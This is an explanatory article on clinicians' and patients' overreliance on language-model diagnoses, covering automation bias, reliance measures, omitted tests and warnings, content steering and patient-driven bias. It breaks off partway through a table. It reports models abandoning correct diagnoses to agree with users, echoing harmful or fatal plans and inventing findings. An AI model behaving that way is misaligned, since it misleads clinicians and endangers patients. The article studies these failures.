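# Overreliance on language model answers in critical decisions: the case of medical diagnosis

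## What overreliance means and how it is measured

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means accepting a system's wrong answer when one's own judgement, or an available check, would have been better. The systems discussed here are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Doctors and patients now ask them medical questions, and some of the answers are wrong.

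In an invented example of this mistake, a 68-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain in his left flank. He smokes, has high blood pressure, and has never had a kidney stone. The doctor first suspects a leaking aneurysm of the aorta, the body's main artery, which can kill within hours. She enters the findings, including a trace of blood in the urine, into a language model and asks for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The model ranks a kidney stone first, then a kidney infection and a strained muscle, with a short paragraph on why each fits, but it omits the aneurysm. Blood in the urine does fit a stone and the department is full, so the doctor gives the man a painkiller and puts him in the queue for a routine scan. A bedside ultrasound would have shown the aneurysm in minutes.

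She overrelied on the model when she gave up her correct answer and skipped a quick way to confirm it. If she had instead settled on a kidney stone and dismissed a list from the model that began with the aneurysm, the failure would have been underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a model's answer when it is right and one's own is wrong. Researchers often study both failures with vignettes, which are written patient cases for testing diagnosis outside the clinic, because a vignette has a known answer and harms nobody.

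### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The doctor could have done what she did without trusting the model much. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat reliance as behaviour that an observer can record, and trust as an attitude towards the adviser. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice.

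A questionnaire about trust is much easier to run than a test of behaviour. But in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the advice in the right places. Schemmer and colleagues' experiment gives a reason. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a program's verdict. People who trusted the program more were more likely to accept its correct advice, but also more likely to abandon their own correct answer when the program was wrong. The effects were small, but they meant that higher trust was associated with both better and worse use of the advice.

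### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied this behaviour in aviation, where designers had added automation largely to reduce human error. They called it automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight in place of one's own checking. In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, ran a series of experiments on simulated flight tasks. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong because the system advised it, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not mention it. The invented doctor made both kinds of error when she treated a stone that was not there and stopped considering a condition that the list left out.

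*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

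Those students underestimated the aid. On average they put its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94% on each of the two counts that Skitka asked about, yet they still made errors by following it. They also did better overall than the students without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid prevented more mistakes than it caused.

In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction did not reduce errors either, nor did printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand lowered errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not change errors of omission. The participants were students using a simplified simulator, so the error rates do not carry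 over to doctors in a hospital. The design can still be applied to doctors, because comparing the same events with and without the aid rules out simple inattention as the explanation.

Clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians about a particular patient during care, was an early form of automation in medicine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises two reviews that connected research on this software to the aviation research. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) covered aviation, medicine and the military. They traced automation bias, and the related habit of monitoring a system too loosely, to how people divide limited attention, which is why people skip checks most often when they are busy. Goddard and colleagues (2012), in a systematic review focused on clinical decision support, documented how often the bias occurs and what makes it better or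 worse.

Some clinical studies have found large effects. The infectious-disease commentary *Black Box Warning*, published in 2023, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. No hospital would knowingly install a tool with such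 a high error rate, so these figures measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often it does harm in practice.

Language models present their advice differently from all of these systems. An electrocardiogram program prints one of a fixed set of labels for one kind of recording, so a clinic can learn from experience which labels to doubt. Okumura points to two properties of language models that remove this protection. First, their advice comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible. The suggestion of a kidney stone, for example, came with reasons that were sound but incomplete. Second, they write in the same steady tone on every subject, so the tone doesn't warn readers when they move into a field where they can't check the answers.

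*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that prose makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. An issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from making decisions to reviewing AI output, which the clinician accepts, rejects or revises. The brief adds that people struggle to think past an obvious solution, so seeing one plausible diagnosis on the screen can keep clinicians from considering rarer ones.

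### Why agreement with a model says little

The simplest measure of overreliance, how often doctors end up agreeing with the model, also counts cases where they would have reached the same diagnosis alone. Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 100 vignettes independently. Both are right on 65, only the model is right on 20, only the doctor is right on 10, and both give the same wrong diagnosis on 5. They agree on 70 cases before the doctor has seen the model's output, so a 70% agreement rate is compatible with no reliance at all.

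Now suppose two doctors with this record see the model's answers. Dr Adams switches to the model's answer on all 20 cases where only the model is right and keeps her own on all 10 where only she is right. Dr Brown switches on half of the 20 and on all 10 where only he is right. Both doctors change 20 answers and end up agreeing with the model on 90 cases, but Dr Adams scores 95 and Dr Brown scores 75, the same as he would have scored without the model.

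Schoeffer and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no decisions, how often a person accepts a system's recommendations does not by itself determine how accurate the final decisions are. If a system is right on seven of ten decisions and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations, the person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they accept. Researchers still report such rates. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the system and eight reported how often they switched their answers.

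Dr Adams and Dr Brown differ in how they handled the cases where doctor and model disagreed and one of the two was right. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on such cases. Each participant first answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)**: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the model right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
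- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)**: of the cases where the person was first right and the model wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low RAIR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Dr Adams has a RAIR and an RSR of 1, while Dr Brown has a RAIR of 0.5 and an RSR of 0. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the program's verdict without an explanation had an RSR of about 0.72 and a RAIR of only about 0.30. They usually kept their correct answers when the program was wrong, but they often failed to switch when the program was right and they were wrong.

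Both measures exclude cases where the person and the model start out both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues reason that when all the answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. Other researchers classify these cases differently. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using an older scheme, in which anyone who ends up with the model's wrong answer has overrelied, even if they gave that answer from the start. Another ten used RAIR and RSR, and two used a third scheme, based on whether the technology's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful.

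The narrower measure, RSR, misses some overreliance in medicine. Suppose the doctor in the emergency department had thought of a kidney stone herself, and the model's list had then reassured her enough to skip the ultrasound. She would have overrelied by the definition at the start of this section, because a check was available, but RSR would not count it.

The two-step procedure also alters the behavior it measures. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one has seen or formed, may lead people who have already committed to an answer to take less from the model than they otherwise would. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the RAIR in their experiment, and they cite evidence that answering alone first may reduce overreliance. In ordinary work, many people consult the system before forming a view, so doctors may have a higher RSR in a two-step trial than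 they would in practice. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise.

### From reliance to accuracy

RAIR and RSR describe behaviour. To find out what the behaviour does to the number of correct diagnoses, one also has to know how many cases of each kind there are. The score of the doctor working with the model is then a simple sum:

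Team accuracy = both right + RAIR × (only model right) + RSR × (only clinician right)

The formula assumes that the doctor keeps every answer that she and the model both got right, and that shared errors, the cases both got wrong, stay wrong because neither can correct the other. Either assumption could fail. A doctor might read through a long differential and abandon a correct diagnosis that the model had also ranked first. Or she and the model might name different wrong diseases, and the disagreement might prompt her to return to the patient and find the right one. Schemmer and colleagues make the same simplification when they compare a team with the model alone.

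On the 100 vignettes the sum is 65 + RAIR × 20 + RSR × 10.

| What the doctor does | RAIR | RSR | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0 | 1 | 75 |
| Tosses a coin at every disagreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Chooses somewhat better than chance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 83 |
| Always defers to the model | 1 | 0 | 85 |
| Accepts most good advice, resists half the bad | 0.9 | 0.5 | 88 |
| Chooses perfectly | 1 | 1 | 95 |

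Settling each disagreement between doctor and model by coin flip takes no judgement, yet it adds five correct diagnoses to the doctor's own score, because the model is right in twice as many of the disagreements as the doctor is. Improvement in a trial where doctors use a model therefore does not show that they can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

The doctor with 0.6 on both measures has some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. She gets eight more cases right than she would alone, but two fewer than the model would. By Schemmer and colleagues' condition, a team beats the model only if the doctor keeps a right answer against wrong advice in more cases than she keeps a wrong answer against right advice, that is, if RSR × (only clinician right) is larger than (1 − RAIR) × (only model right). Here she does the first in 6 cases and the second in 8. With a RAIR of 0.9 and an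 RSR of 0.5, the counts are 5 and 2, and the team gets 88 cases right.

A doctor can do this only if the model's errors have some recognisable pattern. If they have none, she will switch equally often whether the advice is good or bad, so RAIR and RSR will add up to 1. She then cannot score above 85 on these vignettes, and her best policy would be to defer every time.

The doctor who reaches 88 does better than she would alone and better than the model, but she is both overrelying and underrelying. She gave up 5 correct diagnoses because the model contradicted them, and she rejected 2 correct answers that would have fixed her mistakes. Skitka's students were in a similar position with their imperfect aid. So were the 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), whose accuracy on dermatology questions rose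 while both RAIR and RSR were about 0.64. A higher average is therefore no evidence that overreliance is absent. The formula also counts every case equally, although a missed aneurysm harms a patient far more than a missed muscle strain. If the 5 diagnoses she gave up were the dangerous ones, the doctor could do more harm at 88 than at 75.

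## Errors in model diagnoses that are hard to notice

When somebody has already collected the facts of a case, the best current models nearly always name the right disease. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) tested eight models on 400 real cases from a hospital affiliated with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In the Chinese versions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra put the right diagnosis first in 98% to 99% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 did so in 97% to 98%. The cases covered 35 common conditions, each with a definite diagnosis, and Xia excluded incomplete records.

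Models score lower on harder cases but still do well compared with doctors. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors, solved about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians who were free to look things up solved about 36%, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the published paper. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that, on 150 primary-care cases, 4.7% of the answers from Anthropic's Opus were rated poor or very poor, compared with 20.7% of the physicians' answers.

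A doctor who uses a language model for diagnosis may read dozens of correct answers before a wrong one appears, and the wrong one will be as well written as the rest. She is most likely to miss errors that leave the text looking complete and plausible, because she needs outside knowledge or a separate check to find them.

### Settling early on one diagnosis

凤凰网 retells a case from the Microsoft paper. Over several months, a patient fell repeatedly, had weak legs, bruised easily, bled from the gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, concentrated on nerve disease, ordered test after test and settled on a combination of several factors, missing the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. One of MAI-DxO's five roles is solely to look for evidence against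 the diagnosis the others favour.

GPT-5 diagnosed nerve disease, which explains the patient's main complaint of weak legs, so a doctor who checked the diagnosis only against that complaint would have missed the error. To catch it, she would have had to check which symptoms nerve disease left unexplained.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle this open stage of a case. They ran 21 models, the newest being GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette unfolded in stages, from the first symptoms to laboratory results, with questions about the differential, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Failure rates were above 80% on differentials for every model and below 40% on final diagnoses (HealthDay, 2026). Rao and colleagues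 conclude that models settle on one answer too soon, while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring rule. The questions asked for all the options that applied, and an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it will fail about 80% of the time. On a question with two options, the same model would fail about 28% of the time. A large gap between differentials and final diagnoses could therefore arise even if the model were equally skilled at both. A model also fails if it lists one disease too many, which is the opposite of settling on a diagnosis too early.

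The same models scored between 81% and 90% overall on the study's measure of raw accuracy, which averages the proportion correct. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, adds that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. Differentials were still the weakest part, with accuracy about 21 percentage points lower than on final diagnoses in the paper's regression. But a failure rate of 80% on differentials doesn't mean that four lists in five leave out the patient's disease.

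Two features of the design also limit what the study can show about present use. Rao and colleagues did not use the models' optional reasoning modes, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. No physicians took the test, so the contrast with clinicians rests on general knowledge of how doctors work.

### Leaving out a test or a warning

A model can name the right disease without doing the work that would justify the diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. In each one, the model must question a patient, order tests and record a diagnosis within a fixed number of turns. To pass, it must diagnose correctly, complete every required action and ask about every topic the clinicians marked as essential. Claude Opus 5, the best of 31 models, named the right disease in 90.7% of consultations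 but completed all the required actions in only 44.1%, and passed 29.4%. GPT-5.3-codex named the right disease in 84.4% and completed all the required actions in 8.7%.

If the man with flank pain had a kidney stone, a model that answered "kidney stone" without asking for the ultrasound would have been correct, and the doctor would have had no reason to complain. The same answer would have been dangerous for a patient with the same symptoms and a leaking aneurysm.

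Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, estimated how much harm such gaps could cause. They took 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients. They then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in these cases. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as an error of commission. Both terms here describe the model's advice, not the person who follows it. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated the potential harm as severe.

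Wu and colleagues' current results, from tests run in 2026, focus on 20 notable general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, the researchers scored doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems.

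Wu and colleagues write that a trusted but incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". One of their simplified examples is an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, for which good advice includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and a warning about which symptoms should bring the patient back. If a model leaves out the warning, a reader who checks its plan line by line will find no mistakes, because every line is correct.

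A separate language model graded each plan strictly against the physicians' ratings, often marking an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Its grades agreed with physicians' about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. But many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and a model or a human colleague might not have interpreted the question as covering these. Wu and colleagues accept that the fault in such cases may lie with a clinician who treats the plan as complete. Their rates best describe the risk of using a model's advice as a full specialist consultation.

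### Invented facts and missing doubts

Suppose a doctor pastes in a note that mentions a chest X-ray but does not attach the image, and the model's summary includes the line "lungs clear on X-ray". The line is in the right place and style, so only someone who remembers that the model never had the image will question it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models confidently described images that nobody had provided, and records from Kenyan clinics also contain invented content and harmful advice.

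Models can also invent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* tested four chatbots, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4, on ten exam-style cases. Most answers were coherent, but several of the wrong diagnoses came with inaccurate but persuasive explanations. The study is too small to give a useful rate. Invented sources are similarly hard to notice, because the name of a nonexistent guideline looks as authoritative as that of a real one until the reader looks it up. Wu and colleagues did not grade citations, so their harm rates don't measure how often models invent sources.

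A model can turn a guess into a firm statement by leaving out the doubt. If a radiologist writes that a shadow on the lung is "possibly" an infection, a summary for the patient may explain "infection" correctly but drop the "possibly". *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested how well models explain such reports. All of them gave fully accurate answers about the meaning of terms more than 97% of the time. On questions about diagnostic confidence, 31.5% of the answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, were ambiguous or incomplete and another 6.2% were inaccurate. Omission was its main error on these questions, at 30.2%. xAI's Grok was fully accurate on 92.0% of the same questions, so the error rate varies widely between models. A patient who sees the terms explained correctly has little reason to suspect that the explanation of certainty is less reliable.

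### Different answers to the same case

People usually ask a model once, so they don't see whether its answer would change on a second attempt. Xia gave every model each case three times, with randomness at its lowest setting. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95.1% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 93.4% and Gemini 4 in 92.0%. GPT-6.2 Sol, a less capable model of the same generation as Astra, did so in 79.8%. Among small models that a clinic could run on its own computers, Google's Gemma 3 4B was consistent in 27.3% of cases, and MedGemma 1.5 4B, which is the same size but has extra medical training, in only 17.8%.

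Some of these changes may be harmless. Xia also rewrote every case in six styles, including anxious, very polite and dialectal versions, and reviewed all 400 of Gemini 4's answers by hand. The wording of the main diagnosis changed with the style in 22 cases, but only in detail. For the five strongest models, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points between styles.

Older models were much easier to sway. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier gave GPT-4, released in 2023, the same facts about a patient in two orders. When the description began with coughing up blood, GPT-4 always listed pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. When it began with the patient's chronic lung disease, GPT-4 listed the clot 26% of the time. A doctor who mentioned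 the lung disease first would usually have received a list without the clot, and nothing in the list would have shown that the order mattered.

This sensitivity has not gone away entirely. Wu and colleagues added details to their cases that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an item of past medical history, and every model did worse on the altered cases. This is consistent with Xia's result, because Xia changed only the tone and graded one diagnosis, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the facts and graded a whole plan. A change of wording can alter several items further down a plan without changing the diagnosis of a common condition.

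### Content steering

The errors described so far begin with the model, but an error can also begin with the user. Suppose the emergency doctor suspects a kidney stone herself and types "probably a stone, plan painkiller and routine scan" along with the findings. The model might have listed an aneurysm if she had entered only the findings. Given her note as well, it puts the stone first, leaves out the aneurysm and recommends her plan. She reads this as a second opinion that supports her own, although it partly repeats what she typed.

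*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "content steering" for cases where a model repeats diagnoses or plans that its user supplied as if they were its own analysis. The paper separates this from ordinary flattery because a clinician can see when a model openly agrees with her, but cannot see which items in an "independent" list came from her own note.

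To measure it, Lopez and colleagues took 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine and cut each one off before the treating clinicians' reasoning began. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, where a configuration is a model with a particular amount of reasoning switched on, and ran each case 20 times under each of three conditions:

- **Model alone**: the model saw only the case.
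- **Expert input**: it also saw an expert's differential, which included the right diagnosis, and the expert's next steps.
- **Misleading input**: it saw the same differential with the right diagnosis deleted, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly propose.

When the input included a clinician's views, the researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. The clinician's and the model's lists would overlap somewhat even without steering, so the researchers measured steering as the change from what the model produced without seeing the clinician's views.

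Instructing the model to work independently did not prevent steering. The share of runs in which its differential included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lists that real clinicians had typed in an earlier trial by Everett and colleagues shifted GPT-4o's answers in the same direction.

Expert input raised the share of runs that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 configurations improved. Part of this gain must be copying, because the right answer was on the list the model had just received. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning.

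Misleading input lowered inclusion by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while the two configurations of Gemini 3 Pro showed no detectable change (−0.7 and +0.2). A misdirected plan and a list that omitted the right answer were enough to make some models drop a diagnosis they would have made alone, even though the list contained no argument for any wrong disease.

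In the previous section's 100 vignettes, the model was right and the doctor wrong in 20 cases, and those are the cases where the model can help. If the doctor types in her wrong diagnosis and this steers the model away from the right one in 5 of the 20, shared errors double from 5 to 10. Even a doctor who chose perfectly between her answer and the model's would then get 90 cases right, not 95. The gain from expert input does not make up for this, because it comes in cases where the doctor already had the right diagnosis on her list, so it can only keep her from abandoning a correct answer.

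In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician dispute a model's final diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right disease if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

| Configuration | Change in inclusion after misleading input (points) | Switched from wrong to right when corrected | Switched from right to wrong when misled |
|---|---|---|---|
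| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | −11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | −10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | −3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o almost always switched to the clinician's diagnosis, whether the clinician was right or wrong, so its agreement carried almost no information. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, but it also kept a wrong one about three-quarters of the time when the clinician was right. A clinician who cannot change such a model's answer by arguing should not take that as evidence against her own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less predictable. It abandoned a correct diagnosis in 73.9% of runs when the clinician asserted the wrong one without giving reasons, and in 42.9% when the clinician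 gave reasons.

### Harmful plans that come back as advice

The misleading input contained 246 next steps that clinicians had rated for potential harm, from mild to fatal. GPT-4o repeated 90.2% of those rated severe and 77.8% of those that could cause death. Even the most resistant models repeated some of these steps. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 31.1% of the severe steps and 11.1% of the potentially fatal ones. These figures count a step as repeated if it appeared in any of the 20 runs, so they overstate the chance of seeing it in a single answer. In 14 of the 21 configurations, the model repeated more dangerous steps less often.

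Lopez and colleagues tested two kinds of fix. In one, they ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, because models did not repeat bad steps every time. Averaged over all configurations, the share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and of severe ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. The filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps and discarded 20.5%, so it reduces errors of commission but adds omissions. The harm from these omissions is hard to judge, given how large a share of severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions. The filter was much less effective for GPT-4o, where 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps still got through.

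The other fix was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure, for example by adding "I am not confident in my reasoning" before her notes. The researchers tested a statement like this, an instruction describing the user as inexperienced, and both together on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three versions restored the diagnoses that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading input, and none reduced the benefit of expert input. Moderately harmful steps that recurred in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. Potentially fatal ones hardly changed, from 3.7% to 2.9%, and one version increased the number that GPT-5 repeated at least once. A doctor can easily add such a sentence, but only if she thinks of herself as unsure, and the doctors who most need correction may not see themselves that way.

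### Patients who push a diagnosis

A patient may be more certain of a diagnosis than a doctor with a tentative list. Someone with chest pain may be sure that it is heartburn, dwell on last night's dinner and mention the pain in his arm only in passing. Zuo, Wan and Wang simulated such patients with GPT-4o mini in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (June 2026). They turned 1,273 questions from a medical licensing exam dataset into three-round conversations. In one version, the patient gave every detail equal emphasis. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest without leaving it out.

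All six main models were less accurate when the patient was convinced of a wrong diagnosis. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 8.5, from 82.3% to 73.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. The errors also matched the patient's belief more often than chance would predict. Each question had three wrong options, so a third of the errors would match by chance, but the actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A patient would see such a diagnosis as independent confirmation, even though their own conviction had produced it.

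Instructions helped less here than in Lopez and colleagues' study, perhaps because the models were older and the simulated patient restated the belief throughout the conversation. The best of three prompts, which told the model to consider all relevant medical aspects, recovered 2.5 to 5.5 points of accuracy. A prompt to separate facts from opinions step by step made four of the six models worse. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model included for reference, fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. When o1-mini made the final diagnosis from other models' conversations with the patient, it recovered most of the lost accuracy, although GPT-4o's result did not improve. Zuo and colleagues designed their patient as a strong case of self-diagnosis, so the losses with ordinary patients are probably smaller.

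### What newer models have reduced

Outright misdiagnosis has fallen the most. Model rankings have changed quickly on Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a 900-case test of diagnostic safety. GPT-5.2 led the first version and now ranks ninth of 20, with 60.9 points against 73.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. AI systems wrote the reference answers, and some of those systems are also ranked, so small differences in score mean little. The cases the company excluded were also harder than the ones it kept, which makes every model look safer than it would be with complicated patients.

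Reasoning models are also much harder to sway than GPT-4o was, but they sometimes resist correction when the user is right. This evidence only covers models up to around the start of 2026, since neither Lopez and colleagues nor Zuo and colleagues tested the current leading models. The strongest models also give more repeatable answers, but a clinic that picks a small or cheap model may get the instability that Xia measured in Gemma and MedGemma.

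Some newer models diagnose better but omit required actions in more cases. In Fang and colleagues' consultations, GPT-5.4 named the right disease 80.2% of the time and completed all the required actions in 53.2% of cases. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.4% on diagnosis but only 39.3% on actions. Between versions 4.3 and 4.7, xAI's Grok rose from 77.8% to 83.2% on diagnosis and fell from 45.6% to 35.1% on actions. Anthropic's models improved on both measures, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 49.8% on actions. The limit on turns explains part of the shortfall, since GPT-6 Astra passed 36% of a 50-case sample with no limit and 28% with the usual one. Even so, a model that reaches the right diagnosis sooner can skip the tests that would have exposed a wrong one, and a doctor who judges it by its diagnoses will not notice the omissions.

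## Why readers believe a fluent answer

A reader who cannot see the error in an answer has to judge it by other signs, such as how well it reads, whether it comes with reasons and sources, and how sure it sounds. Right answers often have these features, so it is reasonable to look for them, but a language model can produce a wrong answer that has all of them.

To show that a feature makes people believe an answer, researchers need to give similar readers the same answer with only that feature changed. They have done this for length and confident wording and, less strictly, for explanations. The evidence on smooth prose and the effort of checking is more indirect.

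### Smooth prose

People usually need to know something about a disease to write clearly about it. A reader who assumes the same of a language model will trust it too much.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compares doctors' replies to 150 patient questions on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, with a language model's answers to the same questions. Four physicians rated 44% of the model's answers as low in accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 lay participants read a mixture of doctors' replies and the model's more and less accurate answers. Readers who did not know the source rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies, and were about as willing to follow them.

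One patient asked whether lung-reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drain. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This answer is easy to read and sounds careful, but it doesn't correct the patient's misunderstanding.

In one of the experiments, 98 readers also guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each reply. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at close to 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. They found the model's answers slightly easier to understand than the doctors', although the two sets of answers did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard score for reading ease.

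These results fit the idea that polished writing impresses people, but they don't show that polish caused the ratings, because nobody read the same advice in both a polished and a clumsy version. Readers who simply lacked the knowledge to spot mistakes would have given similar ratings. The doctors' replies were also easy to improve on, since they were quick forum posts, and one about taping fingers contains several misspellings.

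Length is easier to vary. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate, from a model's text alone, the chance that its answer was right. The questions covered general knowledge and school subjects. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all several generations old. In one set of experiments, some answers came with a long explanation (64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words) and some with none.

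Readers grew more confident as the explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, readers of long explanations had rated the right one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 57% for readers who saw no explanation and 50% for guessing. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fluent writing from the effect of the reasons given.

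### Explanations as evidence

An explanation should let a reader check a conclusion, but a reader who doesn't know enough to check it may trust the answer more just because it comes with reasons.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, tested this on 623 lay people. Each participant judged 12 photographs of moles as harmless or as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, both with and without help from an image classifier. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the classifier's verdict and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

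| What lay participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
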